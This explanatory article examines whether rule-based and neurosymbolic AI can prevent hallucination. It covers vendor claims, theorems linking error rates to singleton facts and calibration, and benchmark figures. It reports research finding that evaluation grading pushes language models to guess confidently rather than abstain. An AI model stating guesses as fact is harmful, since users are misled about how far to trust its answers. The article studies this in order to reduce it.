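# Can Formal, Rule-Based AI Prevent Hallucination? Mathematically Structured Systems and Generative Models Compared

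## The argument that formal rules would prevent hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or, if the system was working from a source, unsupported by that source. The problem is familiar from large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. They are generative models that learn the probability distribution of a huge body of text and use it to produce new text. Some researchers and companies argue that hallucination is inherent in this design and would disappear in systems that use explicitly defined relations (logical rules, equations, proofs) to produce answers, or to constrain and check them. The term mathematically structured AI covers all such systems.

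The idea is older than language models. Until the 1980s, much AI research went into "symbolic" programs that ran on hand-written rules. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, took over in the 2010s. Many current proposals try to combine the two in "neurosymbolic" systems.

### Two senses of the word

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers adopted it for any passage in a summary that the original document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once models could answer questions without a source document, the word also came to mean fluent statements that are wrong about the world.

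Liu and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and it answers Haruki Murakami, which is false about the world because Jon Fosse won. In the second, a model summarises an article about a firm called TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and writes that TechCorp beat expectations. The article doesn't support that claim, and a reader can find the error without knowing anything about the actual company.

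An answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. For example, a passage might give Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives might reply that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage.

Some definitions cover both cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, defines hallucination as confident output that fails to match either the input or real-world knowledge. Liu and colleagues argue that every use of the word presupposes a reference for what is true (a document, a database, the world) and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. On their account, a model hallucinates when at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. A claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts is "unknown" and does not count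 as a hallucination. The older summarisation usage does count it, which matters for formal systems because a rule system can test whether a claim lacks support in the source.

### One question, two kinds of system

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

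Training a generative model adjusts billions of numbers until the model assigns high probability to text like that in its corpus. The model has no record of Kalai's birthday to look up. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. The corpus contains many birthdays, so the model has learned to answer with a day and a month. If Kalai's birthday appears once or never, the probability spreads over many dates, and the model can give a date in July on one attempt and in January on the next. It can also answer "I don't know", which has its own probability, but it did not do so in these three attempts.

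A formal rule-based system works from a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that people have entered. Asked the same question, it searches for an entry with Kalai's birthday or a chain of rules that leads to the date. If the date is there, every attempt returns it. If not, a system built to abstain reports that it has no answer. The rules also let the system derive facts that nobody entered. *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations* (Nihill, 2026) gives an example in which the system derives that sharks do not live on land from "sharks are fish" and "no fish live on land".

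Kalai and colleagues describe about the simplest system of this kind. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database (the chemical symbol for gold, say), uses a calculator for sums like 3+8, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its coverage, the share of people's questions it can answer, is very low.

### The argument in five premises

The case for formal design generalises from contrasts like this one. Written out in full, it runs:

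1. A model fitted to the statistics of text will sometimes state falsehoods.
2. A system that outputs only what follows from defined relations states nothing that those relations do not support.
3. The system's facts and rules are true and sufficient.
4. Questions and answers pass faithfully between ordinary and formal language.
5. Formal terms can express enough of what people ask.

Therefore, formal design prevents hallucination.

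Premise 1 provides the motive for the argument but isn't about formal systems. Premise 2 is close to true by definition, provided the software works as its designers intended. If we treat the knowledge base as the source, premise 2 rules out hallucination in the second sense, because the system never goes beyond its source, but it doesn't ensure that the source is true.

That is the role of premise 3. The rule "No fish live on land" works for most fish but fails for mudskippers, which spend much of their lives out of the water on tidal mud. The derivation that gave the right answer for sharks gives a wrong one for mudskippers, even though every step is valid.

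Premise 4 is needed because people rarely ask questions in formal logic. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) frames the condition using a specification, the formal statement of what an output must satisfy. A guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification expresses it correctly and the system's symbols keep the meaning the user gave them. Otherwise, a system may provably satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing.

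If premise 5 fails, a system that satisfies the other premises still makes no false statements, but it often abstains. "Prevents hallucination" therefore has a weak reading, on which the system never makes a false statement, and a strong reading, on which it also answers people's questions. Buyers presumably want the strong one, since a program that replies "I don't know" to everything would satisfy the weak one. The weak reading requires neither premise 5 nor the word "sufficient" in premise 3.

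Public versions of the argument usually stop after premise 2. A typical example is TechRadar's *AI conversations at Davos have sprinted ahead* (2026), an opinion piece by the vice-president of engineering at UnlikelyAI, a company that sells neurosymbolic systems. It argues that language models hallucinate by nature because they predict likely text, whereas symbolic systems "don't guess" and return the same output for the same input. Its example is the spreadsheet, which people trust not to make up a total. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a spreadsheet with a mistyped figure returns the same wrong total every time, so repeatable output can still be false. The article does limit its recommendation to uses where reliability matters most, which partly acknowledges premise 5.

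### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Companies selling these systems tend to make the least qualified claims. Kognitos, which sells software for automating business processes, says in *What is Neurosymbolic AI?* (2026) that the risk of hallucination is "eliminated by design". In its product, a language model reads invoices and interprets instructions in plain English, and a symbolic engine then applies rules, such as requiring an invoice to match its purchase order to within 2%. That rule would catch a $20,000 invoice misread as $200,000, but not one misread as $20,300, which is within the tolerance. The company's explanation is that the symbolic layer rejects "logically invalid" outputs, but a misread figure can still be logically valid.

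Rainbird, which sells a rule engine to banks, insurers and other regulated businesses, promises "completely eliminating the hallucination problem" in *The Ultimate AI Trust Layer*. The same page advertises a tool that includes a language model and builds the knowledge base from a client's documents in minutes, so Premise 3 depends in part on how accurately that tool captures their content. The consulting firm EY claims "no hallucinations" for neurosymbolic AI in general in the summary of *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), an article first published by the World Economic Forum.

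The best-known claim of this type comes from Harmonic, a start-up that sells access to Aristotle, a system for writing machine-checked mathematical proofs. Its press release for the 2025 launch called Aristotle the only model built from the ground up to be "hallucination-free", and said the company's technology "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025), its chief executive, Tudor Achim, said more exactly that the guarantee holds within the domains Aristotle supports, which are "quantitative reasoning domains". The slogan omits this restriction, which is premise 5. By October 2026, Soni's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* used a still milder description, "aimed at reducing hallucinations and factual errors",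 though the phrase may be the reporter's and not the company's.

Among academics, Artur d'Avila Garcez, a professor of computer science at City St George's, University of London, has made the strongest claim. He argued in The Conversation that a network combining learning from data with formal rules should produce an AI that "will never hallucinate". Engineers would put some of the rules in directly, and the system would extract others from its training data. He concedes that the approach is easiest in niche areas, where people can define the rules clearly, and that general-purpose models need more research. In a later piece for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he no longer says "never" and promises reliability instead. He adds that the symbolic systems of the 1980s were reliable but inflexible and took extensive manual programming, which amounts to an admission that premise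 5 once failed in practice. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, an academic paper from 2026, is similarly restrained. It presents sound symbolic reasoning inside learning systems as the principled response to persistent hallucination, and offers verifiable constraints on outputs.

Byron Cook leads the group at Amazon Web Services that works on automated reasoning, the mechanical search for proofs. Amazon sells a product that checks chatbot answers in this way, but Cook states the limits of the approach more fully than most. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Cook (2025) accepts premise 1, regarding hallucination as fundamental to language models and even as their greatest asset, since it is how they connect distant ideas. He recommends formal checking in domains where one can define axiomatically which statements are true, such as eligibility for family medical leave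 or the correct use of a software library. He would distrust an axiomatisation of what makes a song good, or a proof that a home furnace will not break.

Cook is also open about premises 3 and 4. He told Nihill that humans still decide what should count as true. In an interview for El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* (2026), he called defining what one wants to prove by far the hardest part of the traditional work. Language models can now draft such definitions from documents, though imperfectly. Cook has a commercial product, yet he claims less than d'Avila Garcez did in The Conversation, so a commercial interest does not by itself predict how strong a speaker's claims will be.

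### Three designs behind the claims

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that these people have different machines in mind.

A pure rule system makes decisions without a language model. Rainbird's *The Rae Platform* shows a sample case in which the engine approves an application after working through 351 rules, with no calls to a language model, and labels the result "100% certain". That certainty is relative to the policy the client has encoded and the facts supplied. Premise 2 applies to everything such an engine outputs. However, Rainbird expects clients to place the engine behind a language-model agent that passes it the goal and the facts, and in that arrangement premise 4 becomes relevant again.

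In a generate-then-check system, a generative model proposes an answer and a formal checker accepts or rejects it. Aristotle and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof both work this way, using Lean, a proof assistant (software that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof). *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) cites an example outside mathematics, VeriPlan, in which a language model drafts plans and a program called a model checker tests whether they meet stated requirements. The generative model can be as error-prone as any other language model, but a proposal that fails the check goes no further. The guarantee covers only what the checker reads, which for Aristotle is the Lean code and not any accompanying explanation in English.

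The remaining design builds structure into the network itself, through its architecture or its training. In d'Avila Garcez's "neurosymbolic cycle", for example, engineers extract rules from a partly trained network, put the consolidated rules back into it, and train it further. Premise 2 is hardest to establish for this design. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a network to follow a rule and enforcing the rule. A penalty during training only encourages compliance, since it allows trade-offs and does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule on future inputs. An explicit layer that checks or blocks outputs during use can enforce the rule.

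A network can follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that is given three images of handwritten digits and learns only from the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, even though it misreads nearly every digit. The "never" in d'Avila Garcez's article applies to this third design. If the system derives its answer from the extracted rules themselves, premise 2 holds, and the remaining question is whether those rules are true. If the rules are instead used to train the network, its answers again come from a statistical fit, and without a separate check it can produce answers that break the rules.

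## Why models fitted to text produce false statements

Premise 1 is that a model fitted to the statistics of text will sometimes state falsehoods. In its weakest form this is trivial, because language models commonly give every string of words a probability above zero, including false ones. Anyone who samples for long enough will therefore get a falsehood, as Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). One falsehood in a billion answers would not matter, so justifying a change of design requires knowing the rate. Theorems give that rate for one class of facts.

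### What pretraining minimises

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a huge body of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes. The theorems are about the base model.

Pretraining is what statisticians call density estimation. The corpus is a sample from an unknown distribution p over texts. The model is a second distribution, p̂ ("p-hat"), which training should bring close to p. The standard measure of the gap is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p. The loss is low if the model gives high probability to the texts that occur, and infinite if it gives zero probability to any of them.

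Suppose a model must predict text that often gives the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in its training data. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of −ln(1/365), about 5.9, each time. Putting all its probability on 3 July gives no loss one time in 365 and an infinite loss otherwise. Always outputting "I don't know" gives an infinite loss every time, because the text gives a date. The even spread has the lowest expected loss, and a program that samples from it will output a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

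Kalai and colleagues mention two models that never err, one that outputs "I don't know" to everything and one that recites documents from an error-free corpus, but both are bad density estimators. The perfect estimate, p̂ = p, would not err either, but it would require a prohibitive amount of data. So the theorem has to be about models that estimate the distribution well without data covering all of it.

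### The Is-It-Valid problem

The proof uses an easier task, telling valid texts from errors. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. Each text to classify has an equal chance of being drawn from p, which produces only valid texts, or uniformly at random from E. Kalai and colleagues call this task Is-It-Valid, or IIV. Any language model can perform it if we read p̂(x) > 1/|E| as "valid" and anything lower as "error".

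Let err_iiv be the share of quiz items that the model gets wrong in this way, and err the share of its own output that is erroneous. The result, which also appears in the version that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p assign to the texts above the threshold.

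The proof counts two kinds of quiz mistake. The first is an error that the model rates above the threshold. Each of these adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, but its probability under the model exceeds 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err. The second is a valid text that the model rates below the threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as p does. Valid texts there can hold at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

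The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

The remaining quantity, δ, measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A small δ is a weaker condition, because it requires a match only at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small because any gap at the threshold leaves a way to lower the loss. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and renormalising, would lower the loss. As that number rises from 1, the loss initially falls at a rate equal to the gap, 0.1. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment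 therefore cannot be at even a local minimum of the loss while the gap remains. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

The proof does not depend on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, or on next-word prediction. Any distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, whatever system produced it. Some researchers blame word-by-word writing for hallucination because a model can start a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala allow that this may happen in transformers because of computational limits, but their statistical argument does not rely on it. The argument does not rely on errors in the corpus either, since the theorem assumes there are none.

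### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound matters only where err_iiv is large, that is, where a model cannot learn to tell valid texts from errors. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule, from arbitrary ones, such as that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule behind the inequality from other examples, and they find no statistical reason for it to err on systematic facts. But it cannot work out what Wilkins ate from any amount of text about other people's lunches.

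For arbitrary facts the 2025 and 2026 papers prove a more specific bound. Suppose each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that training texts either give the answer or abstain. Then, with probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm trained on N examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and sr is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.

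The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) relies on the fact that the algorithm's output cannot depend on answers it has never seen. The proof can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. On questions with unseen answers, the model does no better than chance at the Is-It-Valid task, so err_iiv is at least about half the probability of meeting such a question. Since the error rate is at least roughly twice err_iiv, it is at least roughly the probability that a question has an answer the training data never gave.

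That probability is the "missing mass", and the singleton rate estimates it. The estimator goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably have not appeared yet. The third term of the bound allows for chance, since the estimate can be inaccurate and the model may guess right more often than expected.

For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and N = 100 million, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 1.5%. The model therefore errs on at least 18% of questions, minus δ. With N = 10,000, the third term is about 90%, so the bound is negative and places no limit on the error rate. At this singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only at around 330,000 examples.

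The 18% lower bound is close to the highest that could be proved. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that, with the same figures, errs on at most about 20.1% of questions. It memorises every answer it has seen. When asked about a person whose answer it has not seen, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The memorising algorithm shows that these can be different facts, because it gets all the singletons right and errs on people it has never seen. The singletons only indicate how many such people to expect. The error rate is also an average over questions asked as often as they come up in the training text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people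 will see more errors, and one who asks about Einstein will see very few.

The theorem does not explain all hallucinations. Publications tend to appear many times, on their authors' web pages and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. The theorem also does not cover claims that a supplied source does not support, which are another kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that these must occur, because anyone who can check an answer against the source can filter them out. For this kind, premise 1 has to rest on observation.

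### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control completely. They trained "bigram" models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts from the database IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. By varying how often facts repeated, they moved the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose with it in roughly a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

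The slope of one half does not contradict the theorem, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from that rate. But a bigram model picks the year from the genre alone, so it would mix up films even if it had seen each of them a hundred times, and Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinate less. The direction of the effect is therefore better evidence than its size. They found the same direction in large language models that they fine-tuned on short biographies. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, so a test by people less closely connected to the theorem would be useful.

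Their second experiment concerns δ. They held the singleton rate fixed and repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make the model overconfident about those examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, and the fall was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. So a developer can reduce falsehoods by accepting worse calibration, as the theorem allows. Repeating examples also goes against the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data.

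Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, question the 2024 theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for facts such as what someone ate for lunch, but in science, existing data make some untested conjectures much more plausible than others. If the assumption held in science, a model would have almost no chance of stating a truth it had not seen, and discovery would be practically impossible.

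They therefore add a "frontier" of conjectures whose probability of being true is not close to 0 or 1. If that probability is one half, the model should produce one discovery for each falsehood on the frontier; if it is one fifth, one for every four falsehoods. They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and scored the proposals against results newer than the models' knowledge. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct proposals. On this account, going beyond the data produces both wrong birthdays and the occasional new formula, so a designer who suppresses the errors will tend to lose some of the discoveries.

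### Errors with other causes

Like arbitrary facts, a poor model can make err_iiv large. The model may be unable to represent a pattern, or may not have learned it even though the data contain it. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must err at least half the time on this pair, however much text it is trained on.

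Kalai and colleagues give letter counting as a modern example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models answered as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. The number of Ds is a systematic fact in Kalai and Vempala's sense, and a few lines of ordinary code would get it right every time. Letter counting supports the case for formal rules much better than birthdays do, since no rule yields a birthday that nobody has recorded. Invented references may be the same kind of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles badly and that a database compiled from the same training data would be more reliable.

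Real corpora also contain errors, as a knowledge base can, and base models repeat them, including conspiracy theories. Distribution shift, where questions differ from the training text, can also cause false statements. For example, training text contains many questions about which of two things is heavier, but few about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead, and some models answer as if one were heavier. Other questions are too hard to compute. No model can be expected to decrypt a well-encrypted message, though it can respond that it is unable to.

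### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

The argument so far applies to base models, but the public mostly uses models that have gone through post-training. These no longer have to match the distribution of text, so δ may be large and the lower bound may be vacuous. Kalai and colleagues say that an aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where ordinary text would give an answer. Post-trained models still guess, however, and this needs explaining.

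Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. However uncertain the model is, some guess has a positive expected score, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Letting a model search the web does not change the incentive, since it still scores higher by guessing when the search turns up nothing.

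They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), then a model whose answer has probability c of being right expects

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when c exceeds t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.9 it is 9, and for t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 version prints 2 for the last case, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds. The Nature version has 3.

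That version also adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers applied a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. But on a score that subtracts one point per error, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Together, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%.

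When the question stated the penalty, an adapted version of the remedy for the no-penalty case improved the scores of all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. But stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a working remedy, but not that any laboratory has rejected one for that reason. The claim that leaderboards affect how released models behave still rests on an argument about incentives. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 version, and blaming the benchmarks is convenient for a company that sells language models. Anyone can check their mathematics, though, and it doesn't depend on who employed them. Users also seldom say how serious an error would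 be, as the authors concede, so a model that weighs stated penalties correctly may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Is the architecture itself at fault?

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives, and deny that it is inherent to language models. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 work, they reason that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their database-and-calculator program never hallucinates because it, too, can abstain.

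Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, hold the opposite view. They call transformers "coherence engines" because each new token has to fit the ones before it, and nothing in the mechanism checks whether the result is true. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people understand words against a background of time, practical concern and mood, whereas in a transformer tokens refer only to other tokens. In their example, a model asked how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy may write a fluent essay, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked directly.

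They concede that current models are less likely to fall for this one, but attribute the improvement to "scaffolds" that mask the underlying flaw. This makes the thesis hard to test, because no result could count against it if wrong answers are treated as evidence of the flaw and right answers as masking.

A language model can decline to answer, because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and training can make it more or less probable. Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that the architecture cannot suspend, defer or decline, because it must always produce another token, is therefore wrong as stated. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini often abstained, while OpenAI's earlier o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, though its accuracy was still slightly higher. Ackermann and Emanuilov also object that gaps in the data cannot explain why hallucination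 persists after fine-tuning. But they mention that fine-tuning penalises refusals, and under the grading argument that pressure could be enough to explain the persistence without invoking the architecture.

Experiments by Miao and Kearns make it even harder to attribute hallucination to the transformer in particular. A bigram model, which has no attention mechanism and little coherence, hallucinated on up to half its outputs, so transformers are not necessary for the effect. The structural view is still right that a plain language model has no separate step that tests a claim before stating it. That is the best reason to add a checker, but it does not show that such a model must state falsehoods at any particular rate.

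Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion with a more formal argument. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols come to mean anything beyond other symbols. A person can see that snow is white, while a language model has only what people have written about snow. In their framework, each situation has a set of propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable content, and the model hallucinates if its output contains a proposition outside that set. They call such failures "intrinsic to this architecture, not mere implementation bugs", and identify possible sources at every stage, from building the dataset to the user's reading of the answer.

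A hallucination here is an unsupported claim, whether or not it is false, as in the older summarisation usage. A model that guesses a birthday correctly has hallucinated by their standard but made no error by Kalai's. So even if their conclusion holds, it supports the premise that language models will sometimes make unsupported claims, rather than the premise that they will make false ones. The framework shows where such failures can arise but gives no way to calculate how often they do.

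Lack of grounding is also a poor argument for switching to formal rules. The philosopher Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 for formal symbol systems. A rule engine that contains "sharks are fish" has no direct access to sharks either, only the information people typed into it. If second-hand access to the world were enough to make a system hallucinate, the rule engine would hallucinate too.

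Premise 1 is therefore strongest for base models and facts that no rule determines, the case Kalai and Vempala first considered. For the models people use, the theorem gives a reason to expect errors but no minimum rate, so the rate has to be measured.

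## How often generative models are wrong today

A measured error rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model is allowed to look things up, and how the test scores "I don't know". Measuring only accuracy rewards guessing, so the most informative tests count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Recall without sources

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which measures what models can recall without a search engine or other tools. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and tried the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard. The results therefore measure performance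 on expert questions, and a model will do better on what most people ask. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three published measures are

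accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100·(c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes the questions the model got right. After a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash made headlines, VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that the figure did not mean the model was inaccurate. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 91% of the rest would be wrong on about 9% of all questions.

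GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had an accuracy of 62.6% and a hallucination rate of 51.3% in figures published in October 2026. The hallucination rate applies to the 37.4% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 19.2% of all questions. Subtracting 19.2 from 62.6 gives an index of 43.4. This agrees with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, which in September listed Astra at 44 or 43, depending on its reasoning setting.

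When the test launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but guessed much less often, and it came first with a score of 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth.

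The same program would have had a hallucination rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. The rate on its own therefore measures only whether a system "prevents hallucination" in the weak sense, which requires only that it avoid false statements.

### A new version and a disputed figure

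Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also switched to a different grader model. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, rose from 43 to 46, so a fixed correction would not make the scores comparable.

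The new leader is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with an index (now called the net score) of 54, but it does not have the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Carbon a rate of 11% and lists the lowest rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released shortly before. The 4.2% rate sometimes quoted for Carbon seems to belong to a different model. The confusion is understandable, since the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

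A model's net score and hallucination rate from the same board determine its shares of right and wrong answers. If Carbon was right on a share c of the questions, its hallucination rate of 11% means it was wrong on 0.11 × (1 − c). Its net score is the difference between the two, 0.54, so it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on just under 5%. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, those shares would have been 56% and 2%. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, and with a hallucination rate of 4% it was right on at most about 48% of the questions. Carbon guesses more than Argon but also gets at least ten percentage points more of the questions right.

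The table applies the same arithmetic to five models. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers, and the last column gives the share of errors among answers that were either right or wrong. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish this share, but it is probably the figure users most want, because it helps them judge how far to trust an answer the model gives. All values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

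| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Errors among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Fable and Carbon took the same version of the test, so their results are comparable. Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model on the leaderboard, but it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Carbon left most such questions unanswered.

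Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point per wrong answer, so by the rule from the previous section a model gains from answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. If each error instead lost three points, which would raise that threshold to 75%, Fable's score would fall from 46 to about 2 and Carbon's from 54 to about 45. Neither model was told of such a penalty, and both might have answered less often if they had been. Even so, for medical or legal questions, the number of wrong answers is a better first guide than the net score.

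### Answers with sources

Many models can now use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages on the web or in a private collection and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can then take the answer from those passages instead of relying on its training, which in principle removes the problem of facts that were rare or absent in the training data.

Web search works very well for short factual questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 was right 49% of the time in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues described earlier. With web search, GPT-5 Thinking reached 95.1%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. That is close to the maximum, since an estimated 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

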